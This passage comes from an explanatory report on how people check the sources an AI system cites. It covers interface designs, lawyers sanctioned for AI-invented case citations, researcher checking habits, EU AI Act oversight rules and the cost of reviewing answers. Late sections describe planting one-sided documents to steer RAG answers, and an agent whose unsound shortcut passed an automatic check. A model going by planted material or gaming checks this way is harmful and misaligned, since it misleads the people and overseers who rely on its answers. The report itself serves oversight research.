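| PaperTrail | 26 NASA researchers | Opening the evidence and judging it | Trust, confidence and amount of editing |
| BLIP's minimal passages | 8 people | Finding the evidence and judging it | Rated usefulness |
| Attribution, grounding and coverage | 21 crowd workers | Judging | Which answer people trusted more |
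| Confidence and source labels | 5,151 AI users | Deciding to look | Rated accuracy and trust |
| Coloured underlines | 26 storytellers | Deciding to look and finding the quotation | Hovers, source views and trust |
| Boston University's warnings | Students | Deciding to look | Whether people checked |
| Accenture's highlights | Business researchers | Deciding where to look | Accuracy of the work |

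None of these designs does much to help people with the last step of a check, acting on a doubt. PaperTrail's users, for example, had to rewrite the draft themselves in a different panel from the evidence. A button that deleted an unsupported sentence, or replaced it with what the cited paper reported, would make this easier, though people might then accept the correction without checking it.

### Errors that the highlights miss

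Highlights could also make some errors harder to catch. If a tool marks the doubtful parts of a text, readers may reasonably assume that the rest is sound and read it less carefully. Whether they catch more errors overall then depends on how many errors the tool marks.

Let r be the share of errors that the tool marks. Let m be the chance that a reader catches a marked error, u the chance that they catch an unmarked one, and b the chance that they would catch an error with no highlights at all. Highlights increase the number of errors caught only if

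r × m + (1 − r) × u > b

which means that

r > (b − u) / (m − u)

In an invented example, a reader catches 50% of errors without highlights. With highlights, the reader catches 90% of the marked errors but only 20% of the unmarked ones. The tool then has to mark more than about 43% of all errors for the reader to catch more errors with it than without it. If highlights did not make people less careful with unmarked text, any tool that marked some errors would help.

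The automated checkers that Goo and colleagues compared show how difficult this balance can be. The most lenient flagged 54% of unsupported claims, and with it the reader in the invented example would catch about 58% of errors instead of 50%. The strictest flagged nearly all unsupported claims but also most of the supported ones, so readers might soon ignore its flags.

Most of the evidence that highlighting makes people pay less attention to unmarked text is indirect. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that PaperTrail's users may similarly have left the draft alone because they expected the system to alert them to problems. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, raters who saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning did worse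 than raters without help, and leaving an error unmarked amounts to giving a wrong verdict that the text is fine.

In the storytelling study, total hovers over the ordinary citation badges fell from about 90 to 30 with the underlines switched on. People may have used the underlines instead, since these led to the same sources, but the drop shows how quickly new marks can displace the old way of checking.

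Highlights can also make people too suspicious of the text they mark. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in which highlighting the uncertain parts of AI answers reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

A direct test would put errors in both marked and unmarked text and compare how many errors people caught with and without the highlights. The storytelling study did not do this. Its researchers reviewed the 84 yellow and red quotations but not the other 1,256, so they cannot tell how many errors had a green underline. Even a perfect match shows only that the quoted words appear in the document. One participant complained that the tool's answers about hydrogen were misleading and factually wrong. Comparing quotations with their source would not reveal such errors if the source was wrong.

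## Lawyers and researchers who must verify their sources

Most participants in the experiments had little to lose by accepting a wrong answer. Lawyers and academic researchers risk more, and their training includes checking sources. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law supports the filing's legal claims. Courts nevertheless keep finding AI-generated citations to decisions that do not exist or do not support the claims they are cited for. In the best-documented cases, several lawyers handled a filing and none checked the decisions it cited. Expertise seems to help people judge the sources they read but to have much less effect on whether they read them.

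### A brief that passed through two law firms

In April 2025, lawyers suing the insurer State Farm filed a brief in a California case, *Lacey v. State Farm*. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, to resolve a dispute over documents. He found some of the cited decisions persuasive and looked them up to learn more. One did not contain the passage the brief quoted, and another did not seem to exist.

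Wilner's order for the Central District of California (C.D. Cal., 2025) explains how this happened. A lawyer at one firm, Ellis George, used AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning the AI. They put the material into the brief without asking how he had prepared it. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were faulty. At least two cited authorities did not exist and several quotations were false, but some errors were only wrong page numbers.

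Wilner emailed the lawyers about the two citations he could not verify. About two hours later, they filed a revised brief that dealt with those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. An associate thanked Wilner for catching the two citations and said they had been "inadvertently included". One of the fixes was also doubtful. The brief kept a sentence about California courts' scepticism of certain confidentiality claims, but now cited a ruling by Arizona's supreme court. Wilner noted that the ruling may have relied partly on California law.

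Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 and refused to consider the briefs, so their client lost the dispute over the documents. He suggested that resubmitting the faulty brief was perhaps the worst failure, because by then the lawyers knew something was wrong with their research.

The order refers only to "various AI tools", but ABA Journal quotes a declaration in which the Ellis George lawyer names CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The first two are legal research products that draw on real court decisions, so the case is relevant to RAG, but any of the three could have produced the false citations.

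Wilner also observed that the invented material was not far wrong about the law. He did not accept this as an excuse, but it may help explain why nobody became suspicious. A lawyer who knows the law well has little reason to question a correct statement of it, even if the cited decision doesn't support it.

### Invented decisions and misdescribed ones

A lawyer can check that a decision exists by looking up its citation in a legal database, but has to read the decision to check whether it supports a claim. *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, gives an unusually detailed list of citations to decisions that don't exist and to decisions that don't support the claims made. Five lawyers for Lexos had signed two filings in a patent case, and one of the lawyers had used ChatGPT to find case law for the filings.

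The judge described each faulty citation in the main filing. The citations involve 11 decisions, 10 of which exist. Based on those descriptions, the table sorts the 11 decisions by the simplest check that would have exposed a fault.

| Simplest check that exposes a fault | Decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the reference | 2 | There is no case called *Hockett v. City of Topeka* under the number given. |
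| Searching the decision for the quoted words | 7 | *Baldwin Graphic Systems v. Siebert* does not contain the sentence quoted from it. |
| Reading the decision | 2 | *Goebel v. Denver & Rio Grande* does not call the exclusion of expert evidence a drastic remedy. |

A lawyer who only confirmed that each decision existed would therefore have missed most of the faults. Searching for the quoted words would have caught many more, but it would not have shown how serious they were. The filing cited *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* to argue that courts may admit an expert's evidence even if the expert misread part of the patent. The quotation was invented, and in a footnote the court had approved excluding expert evidence partly because it rested on such a misreading. Elsewhere in the decision, the court admitted disputed expert evidence for an unrelated reason. A lawyer in a hurry could have found that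 passage and thought the citation was sound.

Deleting a false quotation does not necessarily fix the citation. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, describes a brief filed in Delaware in January 2026. Five days later, the opposing lawyers pointed out fictitious citations and quotations. The lawyer who had signed the brief admitted that he had used AI to revise it and filed a correction the next day. The correction removed quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. For example, it still cited a decision about spending company money for personal benefit to support a claim that company officers usually have a financial stake in the company's success. The lawyer then insisted that the authorities "are real," which was true, but he also insisted that they supported his arguments.

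*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the AI tool in that case as Perplexity Enterprise, a search product. The lawyer used it to help draft and condense arguments, so the errors may have come from the rewriting rather than the search. In another case, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 over an AI-drafted brief whose faults included claims the case law did not support.

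In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested retrieval, then considered a promising way to prevent invented cases, by putting more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) reports that between 17% and 33% of answers, depending on the tool, contained a hallucination, which the researchers defined to include citing a source for something it does not support. GPT-4 without a legal database did worse. The products have changed since, so those rates are out of date, but the difference between a source that exists and one that supports the claim still matters in newer court cases.

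### What the count of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that date. He mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and does not think there are many cases, "all things considered".

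That judgment may be right, but the database is not enough to confirm it. A faulty citation enters the database only if the lawyers who file it miss the error, an opponent or judge notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. It therefore lacks the total number of AI-assisted filings, which is needed to calculate how often such filings contain errors.

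Invented decisions are probably overrepresented in the count, because they are the easiest to expose. If AI tools stopped inventing decisions and began to misdescribe real ones more often, the count could fall while the number of unsupported claims stayed the same or rose.

Brinsa describes a Stanford analysis that gives some evidence of how many filings involve AI. It covered 127,518 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from four county courts. In Santa Clara County, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If use is growing like this elsewhere, a falling count of discovered errors implies that courts are finding fewer errors per AI-assisted filing. However, such estimates are sensitive to detector settings. On one sample, changing a single detector's threshold moved the share flagged as AI-written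 from roughly 10% to 98%, so the researchers calibrated their estimates against documented cases. Complaints also tend to cite fewer decisions than briefs do.

Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. In a smaller British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64% of his 100 confirmed or suspected entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear.

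Lee warns that his figures do not establish how often each group makes mistakes, so they do not show that lawyers check better. If, hypothetically, people without lawyers had filed four times as many AI-assisted documents as lawyers had, lawyers would have the higher rate of discovered errors, since 64 divided by four is 16, which is below the lawyers' figure.

### Why nobody checked

The five lawyers who signed the Lexos filings each had to explain themselves under penalty of perjury. Their accounts of the main filing are the best available evidence of how a group of professionals can miss so many faults.

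| Lawyer | What he did with the filing | His explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside co-counsel, over 30 years in practice | Wrote it with help from ChatGPT | He was caring for two dying relatives and had meant to check the citations. |
| Lead lawyer | Never looked at it | He had no part in drafting it, and his firm prohibited AI. |
| Senior counsel | Never read it | He was abroad on holiday and understood that the co-counsel was responsible. |
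| Associate | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections | Nobody expected him to review a senior colleague's research. |
| Local counsel in Kansas | Read it all and filed it | It arrived on the day it was due, and he relied on the drafters. |

These explanations come from people facing punishment, who had reason to cite a family emergency or misplaced trust in a colleague because either would seem more forgivable than indifference. But the most important admissions, such as never having opened the document, did not help their case.

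Time pressure played a part. Local counsel had less than a day. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a similar case in which a Delaware lawyer also said he had received the filing at the last minute. Students in the Boston University experiment on warnings blamed a time limit for some of the checks they missed.

Lack of time was only part of the explanation. The Lexos co-counsel wrote a first draft on 28 June 2025, added citations from ChatGPT and circulated it, and the team filed on 7 July. That draft already relied on four of the 11 decisions, including the one that does not exist. The co-counsel took others from ChatGPT for a later draft, and the team did not ask the court for more time. Most of the group failed to check the citations less because they lacked time than because they did not think checking was their job.

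Extra reviewers can help a great deal, but only if they check independently. If five people each had an independent 50% chance of catching an error, only about 3% of errors would get past all of them (0.5^5). If four of them rely on the fifth, half of the errors get through. If the fifth does not check either, every error gets through. This happened at Lexos, where each signature may have made the filing look better checked to the other lawyers and to the court.

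The risks of delegation are harder to guard against when the recipient does not know that AI produced the work. The other lawyers in both *Lacey* and *Lexos* did not know. They may have assumed that a colleague had read the decisions he cited, which was fairly safe when lawyers had to find them by hand. The lead lawyer's firm in *Lexos* banned AI, but the co-counsel worked elsewhere.

The lawyer who signed the brief in the Delaware case chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, yet Brinsa reports that he gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not verify the cited decisions himself. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training in AI ethics. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 and saw no point in ordering more training, because he had already taken several courses and led the firm's own training.

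American courts do not let lawyers who sign a filing rely on a colleague's check in place of their own. The Kansas judge called the duty nondelegable, and *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a California ruling, states that supervising lawyers should at minimum read filings and check the citations. The Kansas judge was most lenient with the associate, who had also broken the rule but had been put in an "untenable position" by his superiors.

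Some lawyers repeat or miss errors even after a specific warning, and haste and delegation do not fully explain why. In *Lacey*, the lawyers corrected the two citations that Wilner had named and left the others. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who, after learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to do it again and then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence". These lawyers seem to have treated the flagged citations as isolated mistakes, when they were evidence that the rest of the research needed checking.

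### Sixteen researchers at work

Court rulings describe checks that failed or never happened. *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) looks at how professionals check in ordinary work. The team watched 16 academic researchers, 11 PhD students and five postdocs, use AI tools for tasks they had already planned. Each researcher worked for 30 minutes on a video call while thinking aloud, then gave an interview. The team did not tell them beforehand that the study was about checking.

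How much participants checked depended on the task. Those looking for literature opened the links they were given or searched for the papers elsewhere. Some who wanted research ideas did not check the sources, and one explained, "It's the idea that counts". With summaries, participants checked selectively if they knew the paper, but often accepted the summary if they did not, even though they were then less likely to spot an error unaided.

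Six participants put off checking information until they needed it for work such as a paper or thesis. This saves effort, because much of what researchers find goes unused. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the check may never happen, and that people tend to keep believing what they first accepted as true.

Participants usually started checking when something in the answer conflicted with what they knew. They also checked when they saw bold statements without a reference, phrases that did not sound like the paper, or a list in which the AI had merged two of the paper's items. A successful check could make people less careful. One participant looked up a quotation, found its two halves in separate sentences of the paper, and accepted the next two quotations without checking them.

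Six participants noticed inaccuracies but let them stand. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4 but decided that the error did not matter for the task. The same person carefully checked where the paper's data came from, which the task did depend on.

Participants checked claims by opening the source, looking for the paper in Google Scholar, asking the AI for better references or comparing its answer with another AI's. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found the passage only after dropping the word "theory". Others could not find passages because they did not remember the exact wording or the AI had rephrased it. Failing to find a phrase in a source is therefore weak evidence that the source does not support the claim.

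Sources that looked relevant but weren't caused the most trouble. Several participants found papers whose titles or descriptions matched their question but whose content did not support what the answer implied. One said of such a paper, "I wouldn't know that until I really checked". Participants also found links to missing or wrong pages. One participant asked the AI three times for sources and got invented references in a tidy academic format, along with the same two partly relevant links.

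Checking a source can also introduce a new mistake. One participant used Consensus, a search tool for academic papers, through a chatbot. The chatbot described a paper as a study, but the Consensus page mislabelled it as a systematic review, which is a survey of existing research. The participant believed the page and discarded the paper.

The study does not give a detection rate, because nobody established how many answers contained faults. It probably overstates how often researchers check, since the team selected tasks in which checking was likely to arise. Twelve of the 16 participants had worked on their topic for two years or less, so although they had learned how to assess sources, they often lacked the knowledge to notice when an answer looked odd.

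### Law students who changed the retrieval

People who do not know a subject well might still learn how an AI system finds its sources and where that process tends to fail. In *Hands-on Retrieval Insight and Trust in Legal AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Koghee (2026) tested this with law students, interviewing them before and after they changed how a RAG system retrieved its documents.

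Koghee concludes that the exercise made the students' trust more selective, without necessarily raising it overall, and encouraged them to verify answers. This is plausible, because a lawyer who had seen an answer change when the retrieved passages changed might be more suspicious when an answer cites a real decision on the right subject.

The thesis is only suggestive because it is a student project based on interviews about trust. Students who say they would verify more may not do so under a deadline. The Delaware lawyer who led his firm's AI training presumably understood the risks too.

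### Signs that experts do better

The court cases also show that experts can find these errors, because other lawyers usually did. Overstock's lawyers gave the court a table of the faulty citations in the Lexos filing. In the Delaware case, the opposing side found both the invented quotations and the false descriptions that remained in the correction. False descriptions are harder to find because the lawyer has to read the decisions.

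Expertise alone cannot explain why some lawyers found the errors and others missed them, since all of them were lawyers. The opponents had a strong reason to look, because an error in the other side's brief could help them win. They also had no colleague on that side whose work they trusted. It is impossible to say how often opponents find such errors, because the ones they miss rarely lead to a ruling.

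Judges have less reason to suspect any particular citation. Wilner found the first two faults in *Lacey* only because he wanted to read the decisions. He learned the full extent after he ordered the lawyers to review every citation. The Kansas judge learned of the problem several months later, when she reviewed the Lexos lawyers' request to correct their filing.

Subject knowledge probably also helps by making some unsupported claims look wrong before anyone opens a source. It often prompted the 16 researchers to check, and it may partly explain why researchers who voted on SciArena tended to reject answers whose citations did not support them. It helps less when a plausible statement has a well-formed citation. The local counsel in *Lexos* had corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, but when he read the later filings in full, he noticed nothing wrong with the invented quotations.

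## What source checks can add to human oversight under the EU AI Act

American courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its citations, whereas the EU AI Act applies earlier, when the system is designed. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other safeguards, such as its rules on accuracy and cybersecurity.

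The article does not mention sources or citations. Checking sources can help an organisation meet some of the article's requirements, but only if reviewers open enough of the sources, and the article sets no minimum.

### What overseers must be able to do

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint the article and discuss how anyone could test whether a system complies. The company that supplies the system (the provider) must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

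- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer), or do both. The article sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, so a RAG system does not need a second reviewer. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

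A reviewer can detect an anomaly by opening a source, which gives them a reason to override the answer. The duty to address automation bias is harder to meet usefully, because people can read about an AI's limits and still follow its wrong suggestions, as the students with the maths puzzles did.

### Which cited answers the article covers

According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under existing EU law. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas, including employment, education, public benefits and the administration of justice. Most RAG products probably fit neither description. For example, a search summary that gives the wrong opening date for a museum is not high-risk, even if its citations are bad.

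The clearest example of a high-risk RAG system would be one used in a court. The European Commission describes a system that analyses the facts of a case, identifies the applicable law and case law, and drafts parts of the judgment. The Act classes AI that helps judicial authorities research facts and law as high-risk because of the risks of bias, errors and opacity, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*.

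According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines leave AI tools outside the justice category when lawyers use them. Article 14 would therefore probably not have covered the tools that produced the false citations in *Lacey* and *Lexos*, even if the lawyers had been working in Europe.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also state that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because only the intended purpose decides whether a system falls under Annex III. Providers can claim an exemption for systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, if the systems do not profile people. ADVANT Nctm, another law firm, gives the example of a tool that supplies references to regulations without assessing the specific case. A court's search tool that lists possibly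 relevant decisions might qualify, but not if it also applied them to the case. Splitting the tool into a search module and a drafting module would not change this, because the draft guidelines treat components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision.

General-purpose chatbots are a less certain case. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft guidelines as presuming that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless the provider has clearly excluded them in all its documents, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

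Article 14 does not apply yet, even to systems that are clearly high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for product-related ones, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A drafting tool that a court starts using in 2027 could therefore remain exempt until August 2030, more than two and a half years after the rules begin.

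The same amendment relaxed the AI literacy duty for providers and deployers of any AI system, including ordinary RAG systems. They previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy.

### Checklists against experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to test compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect faulty outputs, and whether they intervene and override decisions when they should.

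The article's wording fits both approaches. Its first paragraph says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", which suggests that results matter. Its list of things overseers must be able to do reads more like a set of opportunities, which an auditor can check one by one.

Checklists are cheap and resemble the audits that companies already know. But a court could pass one by training its clerks, warning them about automation bias and installing a stop button, even if no clerk ever opened a source. It is also unclear what the list should include, since it could extend to overseers' skills or how long they may work without a break. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards. European and international bodies are working on such standards.

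Experiments measure what the law is supposed to achieve, but they need specialists, and their results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. They also need many faults to give a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. When a tenth of a system's answers cite sources that don't support them, it would take about 1,000 answers for 100 faults to occur naturally.

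Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. For cited answers, there is a good case for always including some measurement. In the CSIRO experiment, groups with similar overall accuracy caught very different shares of the wrong answers, depending on the evidence they had. All three groups had evidence and instructions, so they would probably all have passed a checklist.

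### A calculation with 1,000 answers

Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers with one source each, and 100 of the sources do not support the answer. Reviewers detect 81% of the faults they inspect, wrongly flag 16% of the sound answers they inspect, and take 33 seconds per answer. The results depend on how many sources they open:

| Share of sources opened | Faults inspected | Faults caught | False alarms | Time |
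|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | about 1 | about 1 | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 14 | 55 minutes |
| 50% | 50 | about 41 | 72 | 4 hours 35 minutes |
| 100% | 100 | 81 | 144 | 9 hours 10 minutes |

These rates come from different tasks, and no study has measured all of them in the same people. The 10% is roughly how often Ding and colleagues' participants pointed at citations under answers to their own questions. The other three rates describe the CSIRO participants who checked answers against retrieved passages, and two of those rates are estimates from group averages. Those participants were looking for errors, which were about three times as common in their task as in this example. Reviewers who see fewer errors may become less careful. Readers can use the table to compare the steps of a check, but not to predict how many faults a real court would catch.

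When reviewers open only 10% of sources, the number of faults they catch is limited mainly by how few sources they open. Perfect judgment would raise that number from eight to ten, while opening every source with the same judgment would raise it to 81. The calculation assumes that reviewers choose sources at random. They would do better if they tended to open the faulty ones, but participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened links about as often under right answers as under wrong ones.

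Once reviewers open everything, false alarms become the larger problem. They would flag 225 answers, of which only 36% would have a real fault, and someone has to deal with the rest. The CSIRO participants who had the full article raised fewer false alarms but took longer. At their rates, reviewers would catch 74 faults, raise 81 false alarms and spend about 12 hours 45 minutes, which is three and a half hours more reading but 70 fewer flags. If following up a flag takes more than about three minutes, giving reviewers the full article would save time overall, but they would miss seven more faults.

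### Reasons to rely on people

A person who reads the source can catch a mistake that the model would make again if it checked its own answer. Jain and colleagues' raters were independent enough to improve on an AI fact-checker, but only if they did not see its verdict. TREC assessors tended to agree with labels they had already seen, which suggests that this independence is easy to lose.

People also know things about the task that nobody wrote into the system. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tested AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its figures were within the permitted margin, so an automatic check would have passed them. When the researchers reviewed how the agent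 had worked, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

The agent's answer was right, but its evidence did not support that answer. The scientists noticed because they knew the method should preserve the differences between flies. A judge or clerk who opens a cited decision may similarly know that a court later overturned it, even if the passage on the screen matches the draft perfectly.

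Accountability is another reason. In Gaube and colleagues' oversight framework, an overseer's tasks include judging justice and fairness as well as detecting inaccurate outputs. A system can estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and take responsibility for that decision. The framework also requires organisations to assign oversight explicitly to people with the training, authority and time to do it.

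Gaube and colleagues set a high standard for success, which is that oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. At the most demanding level, people have to correct faulty outputs and leave sound ones unchanged, so that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. By that standard, the 144 false alarms in the calculation count against the reviewers, because some could lead to the rejection of a sound answer.

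### Reasons to doubt the arrangement

The hardest objection to answer is that there may be too much material to review. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Most cited answers are much easier to review, but checking the sources of a large number of them could still take more hours than a reviewer has in a working day.

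In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add that people who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention, which they call approval fatigue. Agent interfaces also tend to show what the agent can easily display, which may not be what an overseer needs.

More reliable systems do not solve this problem. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. The calculation suggests that checking would also become less rewarding. If only ten of the 1,000 sources failed to support their answers, reviewers who opened every source would still need nine hours, and they would catch about eight faults and raise about 158 false alarms. Because only about one flag in 20 would be real, reviewers might reasonably start to doubt their own flags.

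Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI gradually destroys the skills it requires. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that operators of automated systems get less practice and so are least prepared when the automation fails. Such a loss of skill is plausible for a clerk who stops reading decisions in full. But much of their recent evidence concerns people who use AI rather than supervise it. For example, they cite a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which does not show that reviewers catch fewer errors.

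Delegation creates a different problem. When someone gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the steps, the reviewer has to judge decisions that no person made. In RAG, those decisions include which sources to cite, and the reviewer sees only the sources it cites. Organisations also delegate the review. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other, much as the five lawyers in *Lexos* did.

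If the review fails, the reviewer may still take the blame. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for a failure that others had more power to prevent. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can observe what it does and can control it. A clerk who has 30 seconds per answer and can't see the cited decision gets very little protection from a stop button.

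These criticisms are persuasive about volume and responsibility, but the evidence behind them is limited. Passi and Singh draw mainly on fieldwork in one laboratory, and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues is a position paper. The two papers are also not independent, because Passi is an author of both. Neither group of researchers calls for abolishing human oversight. They want developers to make the work easier to inspect, and employers to provide time, training and the authority to stop a system. For cited answers, that would mean giving reviewers the relevant passage and enough time to read it.

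### Sources that support a false answer

The checks discussed so far work only when a bad answer doesn't match its source, so they can miss a false claim from a page that someone planted to mislead the system. The system retrieves the page and repeats the claim, and the reviewer opens the link and finds it there, as with the invented hot-dog-eating championship.

A reviewer who checks only for support cannot tell such an answer from a sound one, because the page does support it. At the rates in the calculation, the reviewer would flag about 16% of these answers, the same share as for sound answers, and only by accident. Opening more sources or reading them more carefully would not help.

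*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which five planted texts per question made a system give the attacker's answer 90% to 97% of the time, even with millions of documents in the collection. The paper's own study is more troubling for reviewers because the planted documents were accurate but one-sided. For 210 controversial questions, the researchers added such documents to the collection a RAG system searched. They scored each answer +1 if it favoured a proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, then averaged the scores.

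When planted documents made up about 19% of the debate material on a topic, the answers of all four models moved towards the planted side, and the effect grew as the share increased. A reviewer could open every citation and find every statement supported and true. Automated measures of faithfulness, which compare an answer with the retrieved text, can also give such an answer a high score. The study tested models, not human reviewers, so it does not show how many people would notice the missing side.

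The researchers reduced the effect by giving the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and a neutral one, and telling it to avoid bias. This moved the average score 0.11 to 0.35 points closer to zero, a statistically significant improvement in six of eight settings. Using equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents makes sense for questions on which informed people disagree, but on a factual question it could give a planted falsehood as much space as the truth.

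To catch manipulated sources, a reviewer has to check who published a page, whether unconnected sources agree and what the answer leaves out. That takes much longer than 33 seconds and requires searching beyond the cited pages. Such searching often failed to help people in the experiments on web searching, and an attacker can plant several pages that confirm each other.

Organisations therefore have good reason to deal with planted documents before retrieval, by controlling who can add material to the collection and recording where it came from. This is much easier for a court's own database than for the open web. Yang and colleagues list web crawling, user uploads and automated data feeds as ways planted documents could enter a collection. The Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements fit this problem better than Article 14, under which overseers deal with the risks that remain after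 those requirements are applied.

### Automated checks, samples and planted errors

Opening every source takes too long, and opening a random tenth catches very few unsupported answers. An automated checker could flag which sources people should read. The table applies the rates of the most lenient and the strictest checkers in Goo and colleagues' comparison to the same 1,000 answers. It assumes that reviewers open only what the checker flags.

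| How reviewers choose sources | Sources opened | Faults caught | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 10% | 100 | 8 | 14 | 55 minutes |
| The lenient checker's flags | 144 | 44 | 14 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| The strict checker's flags | 772 | 79 | 108 | 7 hours 5 minutes |
| Every source | 1,000 | 81 | 144 | 9 hours 10 minutes |

Reviewers who read the answers flagged by the lenient checker catch more than five times as many faults as those who read a random tenth of all answers, and they spend about 25 minutes longer. This is probably the largest improvement available to an organisation that cannot check everything. The figures are optimistic because they assume that reviewers judge flagged answers as well as any others. The sound answers that a checker flags may look doubtful to people too, and reviewers may simply agree with the flag. The lenient checker also misses 46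 of the 100 faults, and nobody would read the answers that contain them.

Random samples cover that gap. They catch few faults directly, but they can show how often the system fails, including in answers that the checker passed. The reviewers' own mistakes distort the result, though. In the calculation, they would flag 22.5% of a random sample, although only 10% of the answers are faulty. An organisation that knows its reviewers' detection rate D and false alarm rate F can correct for this:

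share of faulty answers = (share flagged − F) / (D − F)

Here, (0.225 − 0.16) / (0.81 − 0.16) gives an estimated true share of 10%. The correction makes the estimate less precise. With a sample of 100 answers, the true share could plausibly be between zero and about 23%. A sample of 400 would narrow this range to about 4% to 16% and would take under four hours.

Checking a sample of citations works much better when faults cluster in one document. About nine of the 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief were faulty. A reader who opened three at random and recognised every fault among them would have had a 72% chance of finding at least one. Opening five would have raised that chance to 89%.

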